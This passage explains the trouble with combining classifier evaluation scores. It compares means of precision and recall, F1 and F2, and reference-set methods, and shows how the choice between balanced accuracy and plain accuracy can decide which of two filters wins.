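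Averaging two scores often gives a poor compromise by this standard. The 2026 paper compared arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means for seven pairs of scores on random sets of 1,000 classifiers, with 1% of cases positive. Many of the resulting rankings were close to the ranking from one of the original scores and far from the other. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and according to *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025), it is far from the best compromise between them. Changing the weighting can also reverse the order of two filters. F2, which gives recall more weight than precision, is 0.68 for A and 0.54 for B, whereas F1 ranks B above A.

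The midpoint depends on which classifiers are being compared, so adding one can change the score and reorder the others. This conflicts with another of the group's axioms, which forbids such changes. An organiser can avoid the problem by fixing the score in advance from a reference set of imaginary classifiers, but the score then depends on the set chosen. In the 2026 paper, with 20% of cases positive, the compromise between recall and specificity was close to balanced accuracy when the reference classifiers were spread evenly over all possible error rates. It was close to plain accuracy when they had a false positive rate of at most 20% and a recall of at least 20%. Balanced accuracy is higher for filter A and accuracy is higher for filter B, so the organiser's choice of reference set could determine which filter wins.
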